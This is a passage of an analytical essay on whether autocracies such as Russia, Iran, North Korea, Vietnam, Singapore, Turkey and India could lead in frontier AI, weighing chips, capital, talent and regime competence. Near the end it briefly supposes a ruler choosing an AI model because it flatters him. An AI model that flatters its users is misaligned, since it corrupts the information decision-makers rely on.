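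Baikal now plans its own AI chips for about 2029 or 2030, but would still need a manufacturer. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia's chip industry aims to reach a 65-nanometre process by 2030. Smaller nanometre numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing. Leading factories introduced 65-nanometre chips around 2005, and TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre process. SMIC, which Huawei's engineers find limiting, is far closer to TSMC than any Russian factory is to SMIC.

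### GigaChat and the models built on Qwen

Sber, a state-controlled bank that has become a technology group, makes Russia's most independent model, GigaChat. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, though its engineers describe the design as modelled on DeepSeek's, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*.

Most other Russian developers start from a Chinese model such as Qwen. This is faster and cheaper than training from random parameters, because the developer inherits most of the model's knowledge and only has to add Russian text and further training. Yandex started from Qwen for YandexGPT 5 Pro and from a larger Qwen model for Alice AI, where it reported saving about 90 per cent of the training time. T-Bank's T-Pro and the telephone company MTS's Cotype are also built on Qwen. The Russia Program reports that T-Bank puts the saving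 at up to 90 per cent of the cost.

The comparisons with foreign models are patchy, but they agree that Russia trails:

- In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM, with 100 billion parameters, two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion.
- In June 2025 Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found GigaChat's open-weight models significantly poorer than Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, both from 2024. He distrusted the scores of Sber's closed model, which did more than twice as well on a coding test.
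- In December 2025 the best Russian model was only 25th on the Russian version of LM Arena, where users vote on answers, according to tportal's *Sami su si krivi*.
- GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, submitted in March 2026, is 22nd on MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) page, although MERA tests models in Russian.

Mitchell (2026) reported a stronger version in July, in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*. Sber's own figures in *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* give it 85.3 per cent on MMLU before its final stages of training. DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, released ten months earlier, scored 87.5 per cent. The scores are close, but MMLU is an old exam on which most good models now score about the same.

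Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told a company conference in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, mainly for lack of computing power, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей*. Since Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, this would put Russia a year behind the frontier. Gref has reason to be generous to his own product, and the likely size of its training run suggests a longer lag. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters but uses only 28 billion for each token. If Sber trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the rule of thumb gives:

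6 × 28 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A thousand H100s could do this in about ten weeks. The compute required is about a two-hundredth of what Grok 4 used a year earlier. By the earlier formula for compute and lag, that gap corresponds to 25 months, and the best American models of 2026 probably used more compute than Grok 4. Sber can shorten the lag by adopting published Chinese methods, so the actual lag may be between Gref's estimate of one year and two years.

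Russian customers often choose foreign models. On Yandex's own cloud platform, Yandex models processed 54 per cent of tokens in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) reports that companies also pay unofficial resellers an estimated $1.3–1.9 million a month for what is sold as Claude or GPT. It adds that this access often goes through Chinese intermediaries, who may keep the questions and answers to train Chinese models. The estimate comes from GP TunneL, which also sells access to AI tools and gains if customers distrust its cheaper rivals.

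Russia's AI law of July 2026 allows for this dependence. A Russian company must control a "sovereign" model from start to finish, but a "national" model may contain foreign open-weight components. A subsidiary of MTS told Kommersant (*Модель поведения*) that building a model of foreign quality from scratch would cost hundreds of billions of roubles (at least a few billion dollars), with no guarantee of success.

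Gateway House, an Indian think tank, is more optimistic. It argues that sanctions should have destroyed Russia's AI ambitions but did not, and values the Russian AI market at $6.3 billion in 2025. bne IntelliNews puts the market for domestic AI software at $318 million that year. The two figures probably cover different things, and neither measures the ability to train a leading model. Russian companies have continued their AI work under sanctions, but largely with the parameters of Chinese models and old American chips.

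### The engineers who left

Estimates of how many technical workers left after the invasion use very different methods. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the workforce of Russian IT companies, had left that year and not come back. He said most of them still worked for Russian employers, but he had an obvious interest in playing down the loss.

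Johannes Wachs compared the locations that active Russian developers listed on their public profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in February 2021 and November 2022. By the later date, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers from similar countries nearby. The difference of about 8 percentage points is a fair first estimate of the war's effect, but it may be too low because another 13 per cent of the Russians had hidden their location. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

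Neither method singles out AI researchers, and the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. A member of the team behind Kandinsky, Sber's image generator, joked to RFE/RL's source that nearly all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch-based company that rents AI compute to Microsoft under a contract worth billions of dollars. Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that no company in Russia could have won such a contract, because of sanctions and because foreign clients wouldn't risk Russian agencies getting access to their data.

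### What Russia lacks most, and whether China could supply it

Chips are Russia's tightest limit. It still has enough engineers to train GigaChat, and additional engineers couldn't do much with a few hundred new chips. Electricity is a local problem. Russian data centres had a capacity of 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, according to the Russia Program, which is about 1 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres, but a developer could build nearer to the gas fields and dams of Siberia.

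Lifting the sanctions wouldn't make Russia a leader. Its companies could buy Nvidia's best chips before 2022 and were still behind. Money would be the next limit, since the whole hardware budget is about 1 per cent of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. Private investors wouldn't fill the gap, as Russian AI companies raised only about $30 million of venture capital in 2024, according to tportal.

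China is the only plausible supplier of chips while the sanctions last. Sber and T-Bank began testing Chinese AI chips in September 2025, but in May 2026 Gref said that GigaChat wasn't using them yet, according to Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that the Russian company Rubytech has tested a server with eight Chinese chips and hopes to sell it from 2027. Industry sources don't expect it to replace Nvidia on a large scale. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe Chinese chips as among those already used for Russian models, so some developers may be ahead of Sber in adopting them.

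Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are rushing to order the same Huawei chips that Sberbank wants. Even if Beijing gave Russia a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, Russia would get about 88,000 H100e. That is probably more than it could buy in a year by any other route, but only 8 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. The gift would also slow Chinese labs that are short of chips themselves.

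China could help Russia follow the leading AI developers more closely by supplying it with chips, though this would require some sacrifice. China has little apparent reason to supply enough for Russia to overtake Chinese companies. Sharing open-weight models demands much less of China, and Russia already gets those for free.

### Using AI in war and crime

Russia can use AI against Ukraine without leading in the field. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can find targets on its own, carried a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. Such a computer costs hundreds of dollars and runs a program trained to recognise vehicles or terrain. Ukraine has no frontier developer either, yet Späth counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies that help make AI-powered drones.

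Better models help with some military work. Späth describes how American planners used a Pentagon system that included Anthropic's Claude to select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. But an army can get much of this benefit by running an open-weight model on its own computers, and its gains in battle also depend on its sensors, weapons and training.

North Korea is the clearest case of a state that has skilled people but lacks the means to build a frontier model. Its school team came fourth at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2019, although the organisers had disqualified its teams in 1991 and 2010 over suspected cheating. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, earning money for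 the state.

If anyone would sell North Korea chips, the Bybit money could have bought about 47,000 H100e at the price used above. But United Nations sanctions forbid the trade, and a smuggler who can hide a few servers can't easily hide thousands. The country would also struggle to run them. South Korean statisticians put its electricity output at about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

25 billion kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 2.9 gigawatts

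A single site like Colossus 2 would take a third of that.

Iran has a deeper scientific base. About 3 per cent of the leading AI researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample earned their first degree at Iranian universities, a large share for a poor and isolated country, but most of the best researchers work abroad. Iranian developers rely on foreign open-weight models, much as Russian ones do. The Tehran company Part AI, for example, built its Persian model Dorna on Llama 3. Iran has almost no legal access to advanced chips, and power shortages have closed offices and factories in recent summers. Its economy is a tenth the size of Russia's, and it has been at war since February 2026.

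Iran once had a lively technology sector. Kiselev recalls that sanctions in the 2010s helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow, until members of the elite seized the businesses and many founders gave up. Those companies were far from frontier AI, but they trained the kind of engineers and managers that an AI industry needs.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Singapore

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Singapore can all trade with the United States and have governments that want foreign technology companies to invest. They lack scale.

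Vietnam has the people to become a useful part of the industry. Intel tests and packages chips there, and the Vietnamese company FPT runs an AI cluster that ranked 38th on the TOP500 list in June 2025. The cluster's speed implies about a thousand H100s. But American companies have tended to buy Vietnam's most promising AI teams. Nvidia bought VinBrain, a medical AI company, in 2024, and Qualcomm bought the generative AI business of the research lab VinAI in 2025.

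Kazakhstan opened a national supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips in 2025. Reaching its advertised speed of 2 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations per second would take between 500 and 1,000 of these chips, depending on how the engineers counted operations. Researchers at Nazarbayev University built the country's best-known language model, KazLLM, on Llama. Kazakhstan has gas and coal and produces more uranium than any other country, but its power stations are old, and it has had to import electricity from Russia at peak times. With about 20 million people, it also has a small pool of researchers.

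Singapore comes closest to having a chip industry. Its government estimates that it makes about a tenth of the world's chips. Most are older types, and foreign companies own most of the factories, but Micron has chosen Singapore for a plant that packages high-bandwidth memory. The government could ask for some of that output in an emergency, but Micron needs American equipment and obeys American export rules.

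Singapore also has the money, but it is short of land and power. Its two state investors, GIC and Temasek, together hold well over $1 trillion by outside estimates. The government stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they already used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity, and its 2024 plan offered the industry only 300 megawatts more in the near term. Singapore's national AI programme builds a model for South East Asian languages called SEA-LION, and in 2025 it released a version based on Qwen. Yandex also built on Qwen, but Singapore did so with one of the world's most competent governments and the freedom to buy American chips.

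### Turkey and India

Turkey's place among the autocracies is fairly secure by V-Dem's measure, but its opposition can still win large cities. It has a bigger economy than Saudi Arabia and a successful drone industry. Neither has given it much of a position in general-purpose AI. In 2025 the Turkish software company VNGRS trained a model called Kumru from scratch, with 7.4 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

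6 × 7.4 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

Grok 4 took almost forty thousand times as much. Turkey has no factory for modern chips, and high inflation has made long investments risky.

India is the only state in this section large enough to matter in frontier AI. It has more than 1.4 billion people and an economy of over $4 trillion. Matching Alphabet's yearly spending would take about 5 per cent of its GDP. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three announced Indian sites, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. Together they could hold almost 6 million H100e, the same as the full Abu Dhabi campus. As in the Gulf, foreign companies would control some of these chips, and the sites may be built late or not at all.

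Indian models are still small. The Indian company Sarvam released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in March 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The larger one has about a tenth of the parameters of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January. The government's AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years and offers developers cheap access to some 38,000 chips. India also loses many of its best researchers. Its universities trained about 5 per cent of the NeurIPS authors in MacroPolo's 2022 sample, down from 8 per cent in 2019, and few of the most elite researchers in the sample worked in India.

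If India counts as an autocracy, it is the strongest long-term candidate after China. It could buy American chips for years while it built its own industry, an option that China has largely lost. It wouldn't lead this decade, and by the 2030s its government might have changed hands at an election. An Indian lead would therefore be weak evidence of what a party dictatorship or a personalist ruler could achieve.

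### Scores for the eight states

The table scores what each state has now. A 3 means the state has enough for a frontier developer, a 2 means it could get there with a large national effort, a 1 means it has enough for small or adapted models, and a 0 means it has almost nothing. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a state can't replace missing chips with spare electricity. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, so no state here gets more than 1 for compute.

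| State | Compute | Capital | Talent | Electricity | Chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1: budget for at most 78,000 H100e a year | 2: matching Alphabet would take 7% of GDP, in wartime | 2: trains GigaChat, but about a tenth of IT workers left in 2022 | 2: ample nationally, no spare connections near Moscow | 1: aims for 65 nanometres by 2030 |
| Iran | 0: no known large cluster, no legal supply | 1: a gigawatt site costs 17% of GDP | 1: strong universities, most top graduates abroad | 1: repeated summer shortages | 0: no modern factory |
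| North Korea | 0: no known large cluster, no legal supply | 0: a gigawatt site costs more than its GDP | 1: able mathematicians and hackers, no known large model | 0: average output of 2.9 gigawatts | 0: no modern factory |
| Vietnam | 1: FPT has about a thousand H100s | 1: a gigawatt site costs 9.5% of GDP | 1: good engineers, leading teams sold abroad | 2: growing grid, shortages in 2023 | 1: packaging and testing for foreign firms |
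| Kazakhstan | 1: 500 to 1,000 H200s in its national machine | 1: a gigawatt site costs 13% of GDP | 1: adapted Llama for Kazakh | 1: ageing plants, imports at peak times | 0: no modern factory |
| Singapore | 1: many data centres, mostly for foreign firms | 2: state investors hold over $1 trillion | 2: strong universities, 6 million people | 1: 300 megawatts offered in 2024 | 2: a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older and foreign-owned |
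| Turkey | 1: enough to train Kumru | 2: a gigawatt site costs about 3% of GDP | 1: good drone engineers, small language models | 2: large grid, imported gas | 0: only small research lines |
| India | 1: 38,000 subsidised chips, gigawatt sites announced | 2: matching Alphabet would take about 5% of GDP | 2: huge pool, many of the best abroad | 3: third-largest electricity producer in the world | 1: packaging plants, first large factory under construction |

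## Does AI leadership require an economically competent regime?

None of the eight states in the table above could train a frontier model today, mainly because they lack chips, money or scale. These shortages can end if governments lift sanctions, patrons supply chips or small economies grow. The filter argument gives a more lasting reason to set most autocracies aside, because it is based on how they are run.

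It targets two kinds of regime. A revolutionary regime took power by mass upheaval and sets out to remake society by an ideology, as the Bolsheviks did in Russia. In a kleptocratic regime, the rulers use the state mainly to enrich themselves and their allies, as Mobutu Sese Seko did in Zaire. The argument runs:

1. Leading in frontier AI takes a large, technically advanced economy.
2. Only competent management can sustain such an economy.
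3. Revolutionary and kleptocratic regimes lack that competence.
4. Revolutionary and kleptocratic regimes therefore won't lead in frontier AI.

This numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about one group of states. It names Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the only autocracies clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and puts their combined share at about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its GDP. The essay calls it "next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI because, it argues, dogmatism slows science and leads to bad decisions. But it allows for an exception in which fanatical leaders leave "islands" of ordinary empirical thinking in fields that bring them power, such as weapons.

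The conclusion would follow if the three premises held without exception, but each is a generalisation, and one large exception would be enough to produce an authoritarian leader in AI.

The first premise is better supported than the other two, which are harder to judge. Few countries could match what a leading American company spends, and neither the Gulf's money nor Singapore's technical skill has been enough on its own to lead in AI. A state might be an exception if it seized a model that others built, or if it put its best people into one project while the rest of the economy decayed, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

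### Loyal ministers and able ministers

Twenty years ago, few observers expected an autocracy to challenge American technology. The political scientist Jennifer Lind explains why in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). Observers reasoned that autocrats spend money on jobs for their supporters, that corrupt officials steal from education and research budgets, and that censorship stops the exchange of ideas that innovation needs. Tight control holds back growth, but a ruler who loosens it may lose power, a problem Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma."

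Rulers may also choose incompetent officials on purpose. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits as the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, a rival tries to win over the dictator's chief minister, or vizier, who has to guess whether a plot would succeed. An able vizier can judge this well enough to betray the dictator when he stands to gain, while a mediocre one can't tell a strong plot from a weak one and stays loyal for fear of punishment.

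Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the dictator's security. Suppose that three plots in ten would succeed if the vizier joined. He gains 3 by joining a successful plot, loses 2 by joining a failed one and gets 1 by staying loyal. If he can't tell the plots apart, joining one gives him on average:

0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5

He stays loyal. An able vizier recognises the strong plots and joins them, so the dictator falls three times in ten. But the able vizier also runs the economy better and raises the dictator's income by, say, 5 per cent. If a fallen dictator gets nothing, his expected income, compared with 1 under a mediocre vizier, is:

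plots in 5 per cent of years: 1.05 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.3) ≈ 1.03

plots in 50 per cent of years: 1.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.89

In a model by two economists, a dictator hires a competent vizier if he is secure in power but does better with a mediocre one if he is insecure. One of the economists called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for showing how something works but often impractical for precise forecasts.

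Zakharov (2016) reaches a similar result with a different model in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. In his model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and capable ones have less reason to protect the ruler because they have better prospects without him. AI researchers have exceptionally good prospects elsewhere, though travel restrictions like China's reduce those prospects.

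Both models cast doubt on the third premise, because in them incompetence results from a ruler's insecurity and his subordinates' alternatives, which have little to do with ideology or theft. A kleptocrat who feels safe can risk appointing competent ministers. The models also apply best to people who could help remove the ruler, such as generals and security chiefs. A chip engineer poses no such threat, but the head of a frontier lab might, if the lab's AI could run surveillance or break into government computers. An insecure ruler would then have a reason to appoint someone loyal but mediocre to run the organisation that most needed an able leader.

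### When insiders can remove a bad leader

A regime's competence also depends on whether a failing ruler is removed. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) studies the "selectorate", the insiders whose support a leader needs and who can depose him. These insiders suffer under a bad leader too, but removing him may let outsiders seize power. Suppose they get 60 a year under the present leader, would get 100 under an average replacement, and would get nothing if they lost power. They should remove him only if their chance of keeping power is above 60 per cent. Where insiders depend entirely on the leader for their position, their chance is probably lower than that, and a bad leader can last for decades.

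Besley and Kudamatsu find that successful autocracies change leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. They also looked at leaders' deaths from natural causes, which force a succession at a time nobody chose. In the successful autocracies, insiders seem to have found ways to name a successor without losing power. Causation could partly run the other way, because fast growth makes any ruling group safer.

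By this account, a ruling party or royal family with a reliable way to replace its head should do better than a personalist ruler, whatever the regime's origins. China fitted this description well from 1989 to 2012, when the Communist Party handed over its top post twice. It fits less well now that Xi Jinping has led the party for fourteen years without naming an heir. Gilli and Li (2021) cite evidence of a "dictator effect", in which long-serving rulers find it harder to carry out sound economic policies while institutions get worse. China may therefore be losing some of the competence that brought it close to the frontier. The decline would be slow, because China would still have its factories and engineers after a few bad appointments.

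### Rulers who block new technology

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a broader theory about extractive institutions, which concentrate power in a small group and let it take income from everyone else. They argue that a state with such institutions can grow for a while by moving people and money into industries that the rulers control, or by giving businesses limited freedom. Growth eventually stops because new technology makes new people rich and threatens the rulers. They expected China's growth to stop unless its politics opened up.

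China's official growth rate has since fallen from about 8 per cent to about 5, which fits the theory. But its AI companies have moved close to the frontier even as its politics have become more closed. Acemoglu and Robinson set no date for their forecast, so it may still come true. Even if China's economy stalls in 2040, though, its growth may have lasted long enough for the country to lead in AI.

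Their earlier work is more precise about when rulers block progress. According to Besley and Kudamatsu's summary of a 2006 paper, rulers allow growth if they are very secure or face strong competition for power. Rulers between these extremes are more likely to block it, because they have something to fear from change and no challenger who forces them to accept it. Acemoglu and Robinson add that foreign threats make blocking less likely. A government that believes it is in a race with the United States therefore has a reason to tolerate rich AI entrepreneurs, at least until one of them looks like a domestic rival.

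Even kleptocrats may want economic growth. Under the "stationary bandit" theory, which Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson formalised in 1996, a dictator who expects to stay in power will encourage business because he can tax it for years. Natural resources and foreign aid weaken this motive because they let him buy support without a productive economy, as Mobutu did.

### Growth and innovation by type of regime

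Democracies seem to do somewhat better economically on average. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that GDP per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic. They compared 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, allowing for the slump in growth that often comes before a dictatorship falls. Most of the gain takes about 25 years, which works out at roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is valuable to citizens but far too little to decide which countries can build frontier AI.

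Findings about innovation are more mixed. Von Knebel reviews a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies generally less innovative in technology, and two others that found no such link. One of those two, by Gao and colleagues (2017), compared the patents of countries that became democratic with those of countries that didn't. Rich democracies produced more patents, but becoming democratic didn't by itself increase them. Patent counts are also a weak guide to AI, where a handful of companies do the most important work.

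Economic growth in autocracies varies widely around the average. Besley and Kudamatsu compared growth in GDP per head across regimes that had lasted at least five years and found more very good and more very bad performers among autocracies than among democracies. This is partly because an autocracy's economy depends more on who is in charge. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that growth changes noticeably when an autocrat dies suddenly in office, while the death of a democratic leader has less clear effects.

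The spread in growth rates matters because only an exceptional performer could lead in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that annual growth follows a bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 2.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points for democracies, and a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points for autocracies.

| Long-run growth | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
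| Above 7 per cent | 0.1 per cent of regimes | 4.8 per cent |
| Below minus 2 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 9.1 per cent |

With these numbers, autocracies do worse on average but are about 35 times as likely to have an economic miracle, and they include nearly all the fastest growers. Fast growth alone doesn't make a country an AI leader, since small economies can also grow at 7 per cent.

### Satellite evidence on official growth figures

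Some authoritarian states have reported exceptional economic growth that was partly made up. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP with satellite measurements of light at night. More economic activity generally produces more light, which a statistics office can't easily fake. If the same increase in light comes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, the extra growth may be fictitious.

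According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, Martinez used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and classified their governments by Freedom House's ratings. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so they would report true growth of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent. The gap remained after he accounted for differences in economic structure and level of development, and it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate.

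In a Q&A with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, and instead inflate figures for public investment and government consumption. Spending on a state AI programme would fall mostly into the last two categories. Chip imports and models that anyone can test are therefore better evidence of progress than an announced budget.

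Does this undo the Chinese case? Official Chinese growth averaged about 9.4 per cent a year from 1978 to 2018, which would make the economy 36 times as large. If the whole figure were inflated by 35 per cent:

9.4 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 7.0 per cent a year

1.07⁴⁰ ≈ 15

A fifteenfold increase in forty years would still be one of the fastest in history. The 35 per cent is an average across autocracies and may be too high or too low for China, but no plausible correction would make China an economic failure. The correction matters more for weaker autocracies, whose ability to pay for AI may be lower than official GDP figures suggest.

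### Revolutionary regimes that last

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), studied 20 autocracies that came out of violent social revolutions since 1900. These regimes' radical policies usually provoked civil war or foreign attack, and some of the regimes collapsed quickly. The survivors emerged with a united elite, a loyal army and police, and hardly any independent organisations left to oppose them. On average, revolutionary regimes lasted nearly three times as long as other autocracies.

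A regime can survive without being economically competent, and the theory explains how. Cuba's has impoverished its people for decades without falling. But a regime that lasts also has time to change course. China's Communists took power in 1949, caused a famine that killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961, and began market reforms in 1978. Vietnam's Communists united the country in 1975 and began their own reforms in 1986. In both countries the party was strong enough to abandon much of its economic programme without losing power.

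Lind calls the later Chinese system "smart authoritarianism". The party invested in education, let scientists and students travel, kept prices and the currency fairly stable and allowed private companies to grow under its supervision. According to Chatham House, China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Lind's main point holds, but she overstates China's position when she writes that it rivals the United States in venture capital for AI. Stanford's figures for 2025 show that American private investment was 23 times China's.

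The third premise therefore depends on what "revolutionary" means. If it means a regime's origin, China is a counterexample. If it means a regime that still puts ideology before economic results, China is not a counterexample, because it stopped being revolutionary in that sense. The second reading makes the premise nearly a tautology, because it classes a regime as revolutionary only after its ideology has damaged the economy. It is also a poor guide to the future, since an observer who ruled out China for good in 1970 would have been wrong within a generation.

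### How China grew despite corruption

China also challenges the part of the premise about theft. In Transparency International's index for 2024, where 100 means very clean, it scored 43, close to Vietnam's 40 and India's 38, though well above Russia's 22. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist, argues in *China's Gilded Age* (2020) that such scores mix together practices with very different effects. She distinguishes four:

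| Kind of corruption | What happens | Likely effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | Junior officials extort money from citizens and firms | Drives out small businesses |
| Grand theft | Senior officials steal public money | Drains the budget, often abroad |
| Speed money | Firms bribe junior officials to get past delays | A tax on business, but business continues |
| Access money | Firms reward powerful officials for contracts, land or loans | Can speed up investment while storing up risk |

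Ang asked experts to rate 15 countries on each kind of corruption and found that access money dominated in China. Chinese reformers had reduced outright theft by modernising budgets and payments, while bribes for big deals grew. Local officials also gained from growth, through their careers and through income tied to local revenue, so they had a reason to want new factories to open. Ang compares access money to steroids because it produces fast growth with serious side effects, including inequality, debt and an oversupply of property.

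Corruption wasted a great deal of money at two Chinese chip companies, but China could afford some losses. In Wuhan, HSMC won local government backing for a promised factory costing about $20 billion, though its founders had no record in chipmaking. It collapsed in 2021 without producing a chip. In 2025 a Chinese court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption, but the group had founded YMTC, which became a serious competitor in flash memory.

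Ang's distinction limits the premise to regimes that mainly steal, and even they can protect a few institutions that they need. Russia has a far worse reputation for corruption than China, but its central bank, under Elvira Nabiullina, more than doubled interest rates within days of the 2022 invasion and helped prevent a financial collapse. Professionals run monetary policy while Vladimir Putin's allies run much of the oil and arms industries. Protecting a few institutions can keep a government solvent under sanctions, but it can't create the hundreds of reliable suppliers that an advanced chip industry needs.

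### A Bayesian version of the argument

The premises hold better as statements about chances than as rules. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities when new information arrives, shows how much they can then achieve. To find the probability that an autocracy belongs to a given type if it is able to lead in AI, multiply the type's share of all autocracies by the chance that one of its members could lead, and divide by the sum of those products for all types:

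P(type | able to lead) = P(type) × P(able to lead | type) ÷ P(able to lead)

The numbers below are invented. They describe a world with 100 autocracies and give the chance that an autocracy of each type could lead in frontier AI within fifteen years.

| Type | Number of regimes | Chance that one could lead | Expected number able to lead | Share of those able to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run party states and monarchies | 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 72% |
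| Revolutionary | 15 | 1% | 0.15 | 11% |
| Kleptocratic | 45 | 0.2% | 0.09 | 6% |
| Other | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 11% |

A randomly chosen autocracy has a 45 per cent chance of being kleptocratic and a 10 per cent chance of being well run. Among autocracies able to lead in frontier AI, the chance of being kleptocratic falls to 6 per cent and the chance of being well run rises to 72 per cent. The useful part of the filter argument is that someone preparing for an authoritarian AI leader should think much less about kleptocracies than their number suggests. But revolutionary and kleptocratic regimes together still make up 17 per cent of the possible leaders, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring them.

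The result is sensitive to the inputs. If revolutionary regimes had a 5 per cent chance instead of 1, their share would rise from 11 to 38 per cent. The rate at which revolutionary regimes have produced advanced economies would help in choosing between 1 and 5 per cent, but that rate depends almost entirely on how one classifies China.

### A filter that only China passes

The example assumes that the chances for each type come from many cases, but China is the only autocracy near the frontier of AI. Whichever type we assign to China will therefore account for every autocracy near the frontier. The result will depend only on whether we class China as a well-run party state or, because of its origins, as a revolutionary one.

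China is better placed to lead in AI than Vietnam or Singapore mostly because its economy is larger. Vietnam's ruling party, like China's, came to power by revolution, kept its monopoly on power and opened the economy, and the two countries have similar levels of corruption. But Vietnam's economy is about a fortieth the size of China's, so no improvement in its government would make it an AI leader this decade. Singapore has a more competent government than either, but its economy is also too small.

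Size isn't enough. In 1976 China had more than a fifth of the world's people but was far too poor to lead in any advanced technology. Better economic management changed that over the next forty years, along with foreign investment and access to Western markets and universities. This comparison is the best evidence for the second premise because it holds size and ruling party constant. It supports the modest claim that a very large country needs a reasonably competent government to reach the frontier.

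Requiring an economically competent regime rules out few other autocracies that scale wouldn't rule out anyway. North Korea, Iran and Kazakhstan would be too small to lead even with excellent governments. A proper test of the argument would need an autocracy as large and industrialised as China with a much worse government, and none exists. Russia comes closest, but its economy is less than a seventh the size of China's and it can't buy advanced chips. Its failure so far could be due to bad government, sanctions or size.

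### Could AI make bad management matter less?

Sufficiently capable AI might weaken the second premise. von Knebel argues that if machines did most research, there would be no obvious reason for democracies to innovate more than autocracies. Soviet central planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy, but AI might let their successors do so. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could make a planned economy competitive with a market economy for the first time. One commenter replied that a future economy might be so much more complicated that it would still need markets.

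Excellent AI could help a regime manage its economy, but the regime would have to get that AI first. In the meantime, weaker models might improve tax collection or spot fraud, and open-weight models make such help available to almost any government. But these models can't correct a ruler who punishes bad news. If officials inflate the statistics that go into a planning system, its advice will be wrong. An insecure ruler may also choose a model because it flatters him, just as he may choose ministers who flatter him.

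### Competence and benevolence

A government can manage factories and laboratories well and still treat people terribly. Nazi Germany used slave labour to build the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author argues more generally that fanatical regimes can maintain or even advance technology while moral reflection decays. The filter argument does not rule out such a regime if its engineers are good and its economy is large enough.

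Being badly run doesn't make a regime more harmful with AI than a well-run one, since it might use the technology carelessly but might also be too disorganised to use it for much. How people would live under a Chinese AI lead depends much more on the values and limits of those in power than on economic performance. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare but less moral progress than under liberal democracies. One commenter, whose family has a difficult history with the party, might slightly prefer the Chinese outcome but considers both very risky.

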